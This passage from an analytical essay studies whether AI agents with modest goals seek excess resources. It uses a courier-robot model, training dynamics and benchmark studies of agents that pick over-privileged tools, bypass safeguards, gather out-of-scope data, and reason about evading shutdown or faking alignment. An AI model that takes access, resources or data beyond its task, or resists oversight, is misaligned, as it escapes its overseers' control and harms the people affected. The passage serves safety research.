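So far, c has stood for anything that makes a resource less attractive. For the courier, with k = 1, delay alone might limit it to one battery. If each battery takes three steps to fetch and γ is 0.99, each trip reduces the reward by about 3%, and the robot gains slightly from the first battery but loses from the second. At γ = 0.999, it takes three batteries. Risk has a similar effect. If every trip has a 1% chance of trapping the robot in the store room, and nothing else discourages it, it should make two trips.

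Other people usually resist more when an agent takes more. Suppose three batteries are spare and the fourth belongs to another robot, whose operator would cancel the delivery 1% of the time if the courier took that battery. The fourth battery would add 0.0016 to the courier's chance of success, but the risk of cancellation would subtract about 0.01, so the courier stops at three. Preventing the operator from objecting would raise its chance of success by at most 0.0016, so an agent with a modest goal has little to gain from a fight over resources.

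More power for one agent doesn't always leave others with less. Tarsney describes friends ordering a pizza who defer to each other so readily that any of them could get any topping by asking. If the other robot's operator is happy to lend the battery, the courier can borrow it without conflict. Tarsney expects agents to be at least partly in competition for power when they want different things and won't defer to one another.

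The agent may also value other things, which is central to Thorstad's objection that pursuing some power doesn't imply pursuing a catastrophic amount. The stronger claim, which Thorstad calls Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, is that a wide range of agents would probably pursue certain things so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. Thorstad notes that most people seek some money but very few want to rule the world, partly because they expect to fail but also because most of them find the prospect unappealing. The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne are sympathetic to this point and compare AI systems to nation-states. A state that seeks power won't necessarily destroy its competitors, because it may care at least modestly about the people who live in them.

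Thorstad accepts that AI systems will probably have somewhat flawed values. An AI that slightly overvalues people drinking green tea would count as misaligned. But supporting Catastrophic Goal Pursuit requires a much worse flaw, which Thorstad says could take two forms. In catastrophic underweighting, the agent gives far too little weight to the harm of disempowering people. In rapid swamping, it values something else so much that an achievable amount of it outweighs that harm.

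A modest goal limits how much an agent can gain by taking resources, so a fixed penalty for harming people can outweigh the gain, but only if the penalty is large enough. Suppose the courier's score falls by H if it takes something people need. As with the earlier penalty on batteries, any H above 0.05 is enough to deter it. The paperclip AI gains v from each unit of metal, so whatever H is, taking the metal raises its score once it can get more than H / v units, if nothing else lowers its score. But if H is zero, even the courier's bounded goal gives it no reason to leave people's property alone.

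Thorstad doubts that advanced systems will have flaws this severe, partly because language models understand moral reasons fairly well. Thorstad told GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, then asked whether it would give every living person tumours to speed up the research. It refused and explained why. This is evidence that the model can recognise the harm, but it doesn't show how much the harm would affect what the model did if it were acting on a goal.

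### Agents that face almost no cost

A very capable agent could reduce c to nearly zero. It might acquire resources quickly, avoid the risks that stop the courier, and be too strong or too well hidden for anyone to resist. People have put a version of this argument to Gallow, who replies that a cost is something the agent doesn't want. Assuming that its costs are low therefore means assuming something about its desires, which we can't infer from its intelligence.

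This reply works well for the other things an agent values, since better planning doesn't make a robot care less about its neighbours. It works less well for delay and risk. How much an agent minds a delay depends on its desires, but how long the trip takes depends partly on its ability. If an agent cares only about success, greater ability can remove most of its reasons to stop.

A modest goal limits how much an agent will give up for resources, but not how much it will take when each unit costs almost nothing. Even at a cost of one trillionth per unit, the courier would take only about 25 units when k = 1. If each unit barely helped, taking about 18 billion could be worthwhile at the same cost per unit, and the total cost would still be less than 0.05.

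A commenter on *But why would the AI kill us?*, a post about whether a superintelligence would leave people alive, argues that being considerate would also take few resources. The commenter estimates that even a moderately advanced civilisation could keep the chance of serious trouble from humanity below one in a billion using less than a trillionth of its resources. With so little at stake, even a very slight preference for people's survival, or for their deaths, would matter more than the resources. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and most societies spend far more than that on all sorts of goals.

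The formula similarly shows that a little consideration for others can limit how much the agent takes, even when greater ability makes acquisition very easy. At an acquisition cost of one trillionth per battery, the courier's best amount would fall from 24.6 batteries to 3.9 if it disliked depriving others of a battery by just 0.001.

It is hard to know whether an agent has that consideration, even when it behaves well. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI that acts nicely 95% of the time isn't necessarily 95% nice, because it could have many different reasons for acting that way. If the courier leaves other people's batteries alone, it may care about their owners, or it may just not have needed a fourth battery.

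### One open-ended preference

All these calculations assume that the courier cares only about the delivery and whatever counts as a cost. In *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, another page of the supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that this is unlikely to be true of a superintelligence. A diver with a faulty tank will fight for air but won't stockpile oxygen canisters once there is enough. The same person may always be glad of more money, or of another easy chance to improve the world. A set of preferences can't be fully satisfied if even one of them can't be. An AI could meet most of its goals with the output of one nuclear power plant and still have a use for all other resources.

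We can add such a preference to the courier. Suppose it also values each battery it owns by a small amount, b, with no upper limit. As long as b is smaller than c, this is the same as reducing the price, and the best amount becomes

R* = ln(kf / (c − b)) / k.

With k = 1, f = 0.05 and c = 0.001, setting b to 0.0009 raises the best amount from 3.9 to 6.2. If b is 0.0011, there is no best amount, and the robot takes every battery it can reach. The delivery is still easy, but its failure rate no longer limits how much the robot takes.

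One open-ended preference is therefore enough to make the agent keep taking resources if it values the gain more than the effort of getting them. The argument is strongest for very capable agents, because they need almost no effort and even a slight preference can outweigh it. It is weaker for an ordinary courier that has to drive to the store room. It is weaker still if each extra battery is worth less to the courier than the one before, because the next battery may not justify another trip even if the courier would always prefer to have more.

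Yudkowsky and Soares also think that an agent with more preferences is more likely to have one it can't satisfy. In the supplement's discussion of instrumental convergence, they imagine a superintelligence that cares about a hundred to ten million strange things. If each of a hundred preferences independently had a 1% chance of being open-ended, there would be a 63% chance that at least one was. But nobody knows the right percentage, and the preferences may not be independent, because a training process that produces one bounded preference might tend to make the others bounded too.

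They add that even an AI that wanted only to paint one car red could keep checking and guarding the car, as the courier might with its parcel. A developer can address that by setting a time at which success is judged. An extra preference is harder to address, because the reward scheme may not cover it.

A goal can also be satisfiable without being easy to satisfy. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that an AI might be content with a single solar system, which would not protect the people living in it. In the formula, the courier starts with a 95% chance of success and acquires resources to reduce the remaining risk of failure. A different bounded goal could need a billion units before it had any chance of success.

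An agent might instead have several drives that, like hunger, switch on when something runs low and off once it has enough. A courier with such drives would recharge when its battery fell below 20% and then return to work. How much it would take depends on whether the drive responds only to the current charge. If the courier also tries to reduce the chance of running low again, it gains by stockpiling batteries, even though each drive has a limit.

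Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* proposes giving an AI what it wants when that is cheap to provide, so that it doesn't need to act subversively to get it. For a courier whose only goal is to stay charged, this could be as simple as leaving a spare battery on the dock. Redwood Research mainly hopes this will help when such preferences are the main way an AI's values differ from what its developers intended. If the AI also wants to disempower its developers, satisfying these preferences could backfire by leaving it free to concentrate on that.

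## What training on modest goals teaches

The calculations so far assume the courier robot already knows how much a battery helps. A real robot has to learn this from its deliveries, and on an easy goal it may never do so. It may also learn to collect batteries on harder deliveries and keep collecting them when its goal no longer rewards doing so.

### Noticing a small gain

Suppose a developer compares the two routes by running deliveries on each. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, the developer needs about

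n = 7.85 × [p0 × (1 − p0) + p1 × (1 − p1)] / (p1 − p0)²

deliveries by each route. For success rates of 95% and 99%, n is about 280. For 99% and 99.5%, it is about 4,700. If the battery always prevents four failures in five, n is roughly 15 divided by the failure rate of the direct route, so making a delivery ten times safer means that the developer needs ten times as many trials.

The robot also has to visit the store room often enough to learn anything about it. If it wanders in on 1% of its deliveries, it needs 28,000 deliveries to make 280 visits. With much less experience, it could easily draw the wrong conclusion. After 20 deliveries by each route, the battery would look better 57% of the time, no different 36% of the time and worse 7% of the time. A robot that concludes early on that the battery is useless may stop visiting the store room, and then it can't correct the mistake.

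However, a learning algorithm can respond to a gain without testing whether it is statistically significant. It makes a small adjustment after each batch of attempts, and even a tiny average gain can add up over millions of them. The sample sizes therefore indicate how much noise hides the gain, and a long enough training run could still teach the robot to fetch a battery before an easy delivery.

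### When every attempt succeeds

GRPO, which trains a model by comparing several attempts at the same task, often provides no training signal when a goal is easy. Each attempt's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. In a group of 16 attempts with one failure, the failure has an advantage of −3.87 and each success has an advantage of 0.26. If all 16 succeed, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. At a success rate of 99%, this happens in 0.99^16, or 85%, of groups.

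The table uses the same four deliveries as the basic comparison. The last column gives the average advantage of a single battery trip when the other 15 attempts in its group go straight to the desk.

| Success by direct route | Success with battery | Deliveries needed on each route | Groups of 16 direct attempts with no failures | Average advantage of a battery trip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90% | 17 | Almost none | 0.77 |
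| 95% | 99% | 280 | 44% | 0.13 |
| 99% | 99.8% | 1,500 | 85% | 0.03 |
| 99.9% | 99.98% | 15,000 | 98% | 0.003 |

*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes the training of a language model, gives a formula for how quickly a behaviour spreads under GRPO. In each batch, the logarithm of the behaviour's weight in the model changes by

learning constant × share of attempts with the behaviour × average advantage.

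If 1% of attempts include a battery trip, training therefore strengthens the habit about 250 times faster on the hardest delivery in the table than on the easiest. The starting share matters just as much, because the formula implies that while a behaviour is rare, the number of batches it needs to become common is roughly inversely proportional to that share. A habit that begins in one attempt in 1,000 would take about ten times as long to spread as one that begins in one attempt in 100, and training may end before it becomes common.

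*Beam Model Technical Report* also discusses other developers' finding that most safety-relevant behaviours are already present after supervised fine-tuning, the earlier stage in which a model learns to imitate example answers. The report agrees that this stage is informative, but finds that reinforcement learning can dramatically change how common a behaviour is. Beam's developers made more accurate predictions by combining how common a behaviour was before reinforcement learning with how much the reward favoured it. Someone judging a modest agent could do the same by counting how often the model acquired extra resources before reinforcement learning and estimating how much those resources helped.

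Training can reinforce the habit of acquiring a resource even when the resource doesn't help. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) shows how this can happen in a simulation with 512 prompts and 16 possible actions for each. The reward depended on a hidden quality of each action. The actions also had a trait that was correlated with that quality but had no effect on the reward. During GRPO training, traits became more common if they were correlated with higher reward and rarer if they were correlated with lower reward. Suppose the courier tends to stop at the store room in the same attempts in which it drives cautiously. Training would then reinforce both habits, even though only the caution prevents failures.

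An all-success group also does nothing to remove an existing habit. If the robot already has a habit of fetching batteries when it starts training on easy deliveries, and the reward counts only success, then at a 99% success rate 85% of its groups will leave that habit unchanged. Developers can discard all-success groups to save computing power without affecting what the robot learns.

### What a small length penalty does

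With a penalty for extra steps, groups in which every attempt succeeds can still affect training, and under GRPO the effect can be surprisingly large. Suppose the delivery succeeds 99% of the time by the direct route and 99.8% of the time with a battery, and each step carries a penalty of 0.001. The three-step detour to get the battery adds 0.003 in penalties but raises the expected reward for success by 0.008, so the robot has an incentive to make it.

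Suppose the robot goes straight to the desk in 4 steps in 15 of a group's 16 attempts. In the other, it fetches a battery and takes 7 steps. All 16 succeed. The rewards differ by only 0.003, but GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which is also tiny. The battery trip gets an advantage of −3.87, the same as a lost parcel would get in a group where every other attempt succeeded. The battery trip's average advantage over all groups, including those with failures, is about −3.3. Training would push the robot away from a detour that raises its expected reward.

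The division causes this. A method that only subtracted the group's average would give the battery trip a slightly positive advantage, in line with the incentive. The effect is also weaker if the direct trips vary in length for other reasons, such as people walking in the corridor, because the detour then stands out less. Still, a developer who wants a modest agent to stay out of the store room may need a much smaller penalty in training than the break-even figures suggest. But the same division can also discourage worthwhile extra steps, such as checking the label on the parcel.

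### Learning from goals reached by accident

Developers of goal-conditioned agents often use hindsight relabelling, which turns failures into useful examples. Suppose the courier robot sets out for one desk and ends up at another. The attempt failed, but it is still a good example of how to reach the second desk, so the training process stores another copy of it with that desk as the goal and a reward of 1. This is very helpful early in training, when the robot almost never reaches its intended goal.

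When outcomes depend partly on chance, relabelling can make risky routes look safer than they are. Suppose the robot makes 1,000 direct trips to the desk, of which 950 succeed and 50 end with the robot stuck in the corridor. Relabelling adds copies of the 950 as successful trips to the desk and copies of the 50 as successful trips to a spot in the corridor. The copies therefore contain no failed trips to the desk, even though the direct route failed 5% of the time.

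If the training process adds m relabelled copies of each attempt and the robot estimates its chances from all the stored trips, a route with a true success rate of p will appear to have a success rate of

(1 + m) × p / [(1 + m) × p + 1 − p].

With four copies of each attempt, the direct route appears to succeed 99.0% of the time instead of 95%, and the battery route 99.8% instead of 99%. The battery's apparent gain shrinks from 4 percentage points to 0.8. If the robot learned only from relabelled copies, both routes would appear to succeed every time.

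The bias is enough to change what the robot does. At γ = 0.99, fetching the battery is the better choice, with a discounted value of 0.961 against 0.95 for the direct route. In the relabelled data, fetching the battery is worth 0.968 and the direct route 0.990, so the robot goes straight to the desk. The bias most affects resources held as insurance, because they are useful only in the bad outcomes that relabelling removes. It barely affects a resource that makes the robot faster, and it disappears if the same actions always lead to the same place.

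This bias may not reliably keep an agent modest, because it is an error in the robot's estimates. A later training stage without relabelling could correct the error, and the robot would then learn that the battery is useful. Relabelling also teaches the robot skills it can use to acquire resources. Every attempt that ends in the store room helps train the robot to get there, even though nobody gave it that goal.

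### Keys and chests

So far, training has mostly taught the robot to acquire less than its incentives would suggest. In a well-known experiment, training had the opposite effect. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, placed an agent in computer-generated mazes containing keys and chests. The agent picked up any key it touched and used up one key to open each chest. Only opening chests earned a reward. Thorstad cites this experiment, which used an environment Matthew Barnett had proposed in 2019.

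During training, each maze had twice as many chests as keys, so every key the agent found let it open one more chest. In the test, the researchers reversed the ratio, so half the keys were useless. The agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which only showed how many it was carrying, instead of opening the remaining chests.

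The extra keys added nothing to the agent's reward, and the delay lowered its discounted reward. Langosco and colleagues think the agent had learned a simpler goal: to collect as many keys as possible and sometimes visit a chest. It possibly learned this because it came across keys more often than it was rewarded, so keys gave it more frequent feedback. This goal worked well in the training mazes, where nothing gave the agent a reason to learn when to stop.

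The experiment is good evidence that an agent that has learned to seek resources can keep seeking them when it no longer needs them. It is weaker evidence about how often this happens, because the researchers describe what the agent routinely did in this maze but give no rate in their main discussion. The agent was also a small network that learned from the pixels of an arcade-style game and had no written instructions. A language model can be told in its prompt that three keys are enough, which gives it an additional cue to stop.

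*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), a paper about choosing training levels that prevent this kind of error, uses a later version of the same environment. It compares an agent whose goal is to open chests with one that also values keys for their own sake. In most levels with 3 keys and 10 chests, the two behave almost identically. The agent that values keys may collect them slightly too early, but it still goes on to open chests. In most levels with 10 keys and 3 chests, it makes long detours for keys it can't use, so the difference is obvious. A developer who trains only on the first kind of level has very little chance of noticing which agent training has produced.

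The courier is in the same position if its developers trained it where batteries were scarce and every trip was long. Langosco and colleagues say that goal misgeneralization occurs when an agent remains capable in a new situation but earns little reward because it pursues the wrong goal. That definition might not cover a courier that empties the store room and then delivers its parcel before the deadline, because the courier earns its full reward. Its developers would not see the error in its training score either.

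Looking inside the agent may not reveal which goal it learned either. In another of their experiments, an agent in the game CoinRun learned to run to the right end of each level because the coin had always been there. One part of its network chose actions and another estimated future reward. The estimates were highest when the agent was touching the wall at the end of the level, and the coin made no noticeable difference to them. But when the researchers let the agent pass through the wall, it kept running right all 114 times it reached the wall. A developer relying on the estimates would have expected it to stop there.

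### Mixing easy and hard goals

A small amount of the right variety in training can prevent some of these errors. In CoinRun, moving the coin to a random place in just 2% of the training levels made the agent much more likely to pursue the coin itself. But in a maze where the agent had to find cheese, the researchers placed the cheese at random within a region in the upper right corner, and the agent kept using the corner as a guide until that region was quite large. The amount of variety needed therefore depends on the task.

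For the courier, the useful cases would be deliveries where a battery is available but not worth fetching. The robot learns from them only if the trip lowers its score. Suppose each step lowers the score by 0.01, so a three-step battery trip lowers it by 0.03. On a hard delivery, where the battery raises the success rate from 50% to 90%, the trip has a net gain of 0.37. On an easy one, where the battery raises the rate from 99% to 99.8%, the trip has a net loss of 0.022. The robot scores highest if it learns to fetch a battery only before hard deliveries.

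If it learns one habit for all deliveries, even a few hard ones are enough to make that habit worthwhile. The break-even point is where the gains on hard deliveries equal the losses on easy ones:

h × 0.37 = (1 − h) × 0.022,

where h is the share of deliveries that are hard. This gives h ≈ 5.6%. A robot with 10% hard deliveries would therefore do better to fetch a battery every time than never to fetch one, although nine trips in ten would be a waste. With no step cost, the hard deliveries would teach it to fetch batteries and the easy ones would never teach it not to.

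Whether the robot can learn separate habits depends partly on when it learns its goal. If it sees the address before it passes the store room, it can decide on each delivery, and the best policy is to visit the store room 10% of the time. If it sees the address only after passing the store room, it has to decide without knowing which delivery it will make, and the best policy is to visit every time. Revealing the goal late makes the robot collect batteries ten times as often, even though the deliveries are no harder.

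The order could also affect what the robot does after training. A robot that always got its address late had no reason to connect the address with the decision to fetch a battery. If its owner later gives it only easy deliveries and tells it the address at the start, it may keep visiting the store room out of habit. A robot that got its addresses early has at least had a chance to learn the connection. Software agents can have the same problem as the first robot when they ask for permissions before the user has said what the job is. A developer can avoid this by giving them the job first.

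### Variety and general strategies

However, more varied training could also encourage models to acquire resources. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at several AI organisations, introduces a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a model's traits more or less common. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments. Seeking reward is one such strategy, and acquiring generally useful resources could be another.

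This might happen because varied training makes a general resource easier to learn about than the local knowledge that could replace it. Suppose the developers can run 10,000 deliveries. If all of them take place in one building, the robot can learn which corridor tends to get blocked, and then it may not need a spare battery. If the developers spread them over 100 buildings, the robot makes only 100 deliveries in each. That is too few to reliably tell a route that works 95% of the time from one that works 99% of the time, and what the robot learns about one building's corridors is useless in the next. But it can learn about batteries from all 10,000 deliveries, because batteries help in every building.

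This doesn't contradict the CoinRun result, because moving the coin separated the intended goal from what the agent had confused it with. Adding more buildings doesn't separate the intended goal from collecting batteries if batteries are scarce and useful in all of them. Developers of a modest agent should therefore vary how much a resource helps, and include places where it is plentiful but unnecessary.

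The evidence about reward-seeking is mixed. Earlier in 2026, Apollo Research and OpenAI took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different points in a training run and gave each one documents describing what its grader liked and what someone else, such as its users, liked. Later versions sided more with the grader. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate this with Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. The effect did not appear. This suggests that the tendency depends on the model or on how its developers trained it, though one replication on one model can't show that the original result was wrong.

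### Instrumental reasoning in OLMo-3

Alparslan and colleagues used the same family of open models to study how reinforcement learning on checkable answers affects instrumental reasoning. Many tasks with checkable answers, such as solving a mathematics problem or passing a set of tests, have bounded goals.

The researchers tested 16 successive versions of a model with 7 billion parameters on 76 items from InstrumentalEval, a benchmark with six categories: evading shutdown, hacking computer systems, making copies of itself, hiding unwanted behaviour, strategically appearing aligned, and deception. Another language model, GPT-4o, scored each response from 0 to 1 for signs of the behaviour being tested. The instrumental rate is the share of responses that scored at least 0.5.

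| Stage of training | Instrumental rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| After supervised fine-tuning | 25.0% | 15.8–35.5% |
| After preference training, before reinforcement learning | 38.2% | 27.6–48.7% |
| Step 200 of reinforcement learning | 46.1% | 34.2–57.9% |
| Step 800 | 22.4% | 13.2–31.6% |
| Final model | 11.8% | 5.3–19.7% |

Much of the early rise happened while the model was learning from pairs of better and worse answers, before reinforcement learning on checkable tasks started. The peak at step 200 is also less certain than it looks, because the rate was 34.2% at step 175 and 38.2% at step 275, and each test item changes it by 1.3 percentage points. The later decline is steadier. Between supervised fine-tuning and the final model, 13 items stopped producing instrumental reasoning and 3 started. A larger 32-billion-parameter model in the same family went from 35.5%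 to 22.4%, though the researchers tested only those two versions of it.

The average score fell by about a quarter, from 0.303 to 0.224, while the instrumental rate fell by more than half. Some responses evidently moved from just above the 0.5 cut-off to just below it.

A second judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, offers little support for the trend. The two judges agreed on 68.75% of responses on average, which Alparslan and colleagues call moderate. Agreement was lowest at step 200, at 55.3%, and highest for the final model, at 88.2%. But 88.2% is also the share of the final model's responses that GPT-4o did not flag. Similarly, after supervised fine-tuning, GPT-4o flagged 25% of responses and the judges agreed on 75%. At both points, the average difference between the judges' scores also equals GPT-4o's average score. One would expect these figures if Gemini had scored nearly every response close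 to zero. The apparent improvement in agreement would then only reflect GPT-4o flagging fewer responses, and the trend would depend on one judge.

The length limit could also matter. The researchers cut off every response at 1,024 tokens, and reasoning models often write more as reinforcement learning continues. Some responses from later versions may have ended while the model was still working through the scenario, before it described a plan.

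Even if the decline is real, it concerns what the model wrote about imagined situations. The model had no chance to acquire real resources, and none of the six categories is resource acquisition. Alparslan and colleagues note that a lower score for strategically appearing aligned could mean that the model reasons this way less often, or only that it expresses such reasoning less often. They suggest that training a model by checking its answers to specific tasks may give it little direct incentive to acquire resources or preserve itself, which fits the small gains available on easy goals. Their results don't test that explanation against others.

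The test items also differ from the tasks the model trained on. In one, the model is in charge of a climate conference and is asked to ensure the greatest possible positive impact. In another, it is told to maximise a team's productivity and that its boss may replace it. These goals are open-ended, so the study measures how training on bounded tasks affects a model's reasoning about much larger ones. The developers of a courier robot would also need to know what it does when its only job is to deliver one parcel and the store-room door is open.

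## Testing a trained agent for resource-gathering

The courier robot's developers can leave the store-room door open, give the robot some deliveries and count how often it goes in. A single count is hard to interpret, because a robot that fetches a battery before 60% of its deliveries might be weighing each case sensibly or might have a habit that training never corrected. The developers learn more by varying how much the battery helps and checking whether the robot's behaviour changes with it.

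### Building the test

The robot must be free to take a battery but able to complete the task without one. The developers also need a score so they can calculate the best plan. Suppose they tell the robot that a delivery earns 1,000 points, that each step loses 5 points, and that a failed attempt ends the delivery. The base setting gives the robot 20 steps in total and uses the courier's usual two routes, a direct route of 4 steps with a 95% success rate and a battery route of 7 steps with a 99% success rate. By the detour test, the direct route is worth 950 − 20 = 930 points on average and the battery route is worth 990 − 35 = 955, so the robot should fetch the battery.

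The developers then change one factor at a time and repeat the calculation. The last three columns of the table show how often each of three imaginary robots fetches the battery in 100 deliveries.

| Change from the base setting | Best plan (points gained by fetching) | Robot A | Robot B | Robot C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Fetch (+25) | 88 | 97 | 2 |
| Success is 50% direct, 90% with battery | Fetch (+385) | 99 | 98 | 1 |
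| Success is 99% direct, 99.8% with battery | Direct (−7) | 14 | 96 | 0 |
| Detour takes 10 steps | Direct (−10) | 11 | 95 | 0 |
| Robot has only 6 steps | Direct (−960) | 1 | 93 | 0 |
| Robot should take the shortest plan that works at least 90% of the time | Direct (no gain) | 6 | 96 | 1 |

Everything else should stay the same, including the wording of the instructions. The developers should also repeat the base setting with a battery that the robot knows is flat. If the robot fetches the flat battery as often as a charged one, it isn't fetching batteries for their power.

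Testers also have to decide whether to tell the robot the success rates. If they do, the test measures how the robot responds to an incentive it knows about. If they don't, the robot has to learn the rates from experience, so the test also measures whether it notices the incentive, which could take thousands of attempts on an easy delivery. Running both versions is worthwhile because a robot that fetches the battery only when it knows the rates has a different problem from one that never fetches it.

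### Reading the results

Robot A fetches the battery when doing so gains points and mostly leaves it alone otherwise, which suggests planning. Its mistakes also lose few points. Fetching the battery 14 times when each trip loses 7 points comes to an average loss of about 1 point per delivery. A cruder rule, such as "fetch a battery when the direct route fails more than 3% of the time", would match the best plan in the first three rows but fail in the last three. To also rule out memorised answers, the developers should test the robot in buildings it never saw in training.

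Robot B fetches the battery in every setting. In the first four rows, this might be because its only goal is to get the parcel delivered, especially if its developers trained it without a step penalty. A robot with that goal would gain from the battery in those rows, whatever the developers told it about points. But it would not go to the store room with only 6 steps available, because the parcel would then be late. Robot B goes anyway and loses 93 deliveries out of 100 by doing so, which is good evidence of a learned habit, like that of the agent that kept collecting keys it couldn't use.

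Robot C almost never fetches the battery. A lack of incentive can't explain this, because in the second row the battery is worth 385 points. The robot may not have noticed that batteries help, in which case telling it should change its behaviour. Or it may know this and hold back, perhaps because it treats the batteries as someone else's property. The developers could test this by putting up a sign saying anyone may take one. If they had run only the easy deliveries, they couldn't have distinguished Robot C from a robot that plans well.

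The developers should put forty batteries on the shelf and record how many the robot takes, because counting its visits doesn't measure how much it would take. They should also let the robot keep running after it delivers the parcel, because a test that ends at delivery can't detect whether it goes back for more.

### How many deliveries to run

Developers need 280 deliveries by each route to find out whether the battery helps. They usually need far fewer to find out whether the robot fetches it, because each delivery shows directly whether the robot fetched the battery. The same formula applies, with fetching rates in place of success rates. If the robot fetches the battery 70% of the time in one setting and 30% in another, the developers need about 20 deliveries in each setting to detect the difference. They need about 200 in each to detect a difference between 20% and 10%, and about 2,300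 to detect one between 2% and 1%.

A hundred deliveries per setting would therefore be plenty for the three robots in the table. However, comparing five changed settings with the base creates five chances of a false alarm. Lowering the significance level for each comparison from 5% to 1% corrects for this and requires about 50% more deliveries.

If the robot never fetches a battery in n deliveries, the developers can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/n. They would need 100 deliveries without a fetch to rule out rates above 3%, and 300 to rule out rates above 1%. At a rate of 1%, an agent that makes a million deliveries would fetch a battery about 10,000 times.

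These numbers are valid only if each delivery provides new information. A language model set to choose its most likely answer will do nearly the same thing every time it gets the same prompt, so 100 repeats may provide little more information than one. It is better to test the robot in 100 different buildings, using both settings in each. Suppose it behaves the same way in both settings in 70 buildings, fetches the battery only in the first setting in 24, and fetches it only in the second in 6. Only the 30 buildings where its behaviour changed provide evidence about the difference between the settings. If the settings made no difference, a split at least as uneven as 24 to 6 would happen about once in 700 tests.

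### Agents that take more access than they need

Permissions are a convenient resource to test because an agent can often get more of them without taking extra steps. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) introduces ToolPrivBench, a set of 544 simulated tasks. Each task comes with six tools, three with ordinary permissions and three with broader ones, such as the power to skip a validation check or write directly to a database. Two language models and then human reviewers checked that every tool could do the job alone, so an agent never needs a broader one.

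The agent has five turns, and ordinary tools may fail temporarily, for example with a connection error. The main measure is how often an agent uses a powerful tool before trying all the ordinary ones. Six of the eleven models did this in more than 30% of tasks. The highest rate was 64.9%, for the small open model Qwen3-8B, while Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 were below 10%. Tool failures made a large difference. GPT-5.2 chose a powerful tool first in only 5 tasks, but it chose one after trying one ordinary tool in 13 tasks, and after trying two in 35.

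Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, came much closer to the courier test by changing one factor at a time. They ran the same 544 tasks on eight models, totalling 27,456 runs, and kept the tools in the same shuffled order. When every tool worked on its first call, Qwen3-8B used a powerful tool in 8.1% of tasks and the larger Qwen3-30B-A3B did so in 6.1%. When each ordinary tool failed on its first call, the two models turned to a powerful tool before trying all the ordinary ones in 56.6% and 63.4% of tasks, respectively.

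This looks more like a response to incentives than a fixed habit. Using the powerful tools carries no penalty, like using the spare battery on the courier's dock, but an agent gains nothing from them while ordinary tools work. After an error, it may reasonably think that the ordinary tools have become less reliable. It would be wrong in this test, where every ordinary tool works on the second call, but it can't know that in advance. The results don't show that the agents reasoned this way, and a simple rule to try something stronger after an error would produce the same pattern.

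Parkinson and colleagues also tried telling the agents to prefer the least powerful tool and labelling each tool with its level of privilege, separately and together. The table shows the effect of the two together on four of the models. "Too early" means before the agent had tried all three ordinary tools.

| Model | Used a powerful tool too early | Used a powerful tool at any point | Finished without one |
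|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 63.4% → 6.8% | 87.7% → 67.5% | 11.8% → 31.2% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 38.4% → 2.9% | 77.2% → 39.3% | 18.8% → 51.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.7% → 0.0% | 16.0% → 2.4% | 50.9% → 65.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.5% → 0.9% | 7.9% → 3.3% | 11.9% → 20.0% |

The first column overstates the improvement. An agent can avoid being "too early" by trying each ordinary tool once, getting three errors and then using a powerful one, even though a second try with any ordinary tool would have worked. With labels alone, this is mostly what happened on four of the models. A tester who wants to know whether an agent takes more than it needs should therefore use the second column, alongside how often the agent finishes the job.

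Task completion matters because an agent that gives up also gathers no resources. With the labels, Llama-3.1-8B chose powerful tools less often, but the share of tasks it completed fell from 82.0% to 45.2%, partly because it kept calling tools that didn't exist. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed only 19.9% of tasks without any added guidance. It usually tried each ordinary tool once and then reported the problem, often explaining that it had deliberately avoided the powerful tools. Both models' unfinished tasks are scored the same way, although most owners would much prefer Sonnet's behavior.

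The rates depend heavily on the set-up. Yang and colleagues measured 55.9% for Llama-3.1-8B, while Parkinson and colleagues measured 12.9% for the same model on the same tasks. Even irrelevant text can change the results. When Parkinson and colleagues labelled the tools with typical response times, DeepSeek-v3.2's rate of early use rose from 18.6% to 30.7%. A developer who adds a sentence about batteries to the courier's instructions should therefore also test an unrelated sentence of the same length.

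Information is another resource that agents take beyond what a task requires. *PrivacyPeek* (2026) found that all ten agents it tested acquired data outside the scope of their task, at rates from 6.77% for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct to 51.95% for Claude Sonnet 4. Counting only completed tasks raised the rate for every agent, so refusals had been lowering the overall rates. Agents that completed more tasks also tended to acquire more data, with a rank correlation of 0.82. More capable agents may seek more data, or they may just get far enough into a task to come across more.

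Neither benchmark measures stockpiling, but ToolPrivBench comes close in tasks where a powerful tool grants access that lasts longer than the task needs. GPT-5.2 overreached in 16.5% of these tasks and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6.6%, each model's highest rate across the five types of risk. Across most of the models, though, the most common choices were tools that granted higher authority or bypassed a safeguard. Yang and colleagues suggest that agents prefer these tools because they remove obstacles, which is a reason to use power for the current task rather than save it for later ones.

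### Overstepping limits to finish a task

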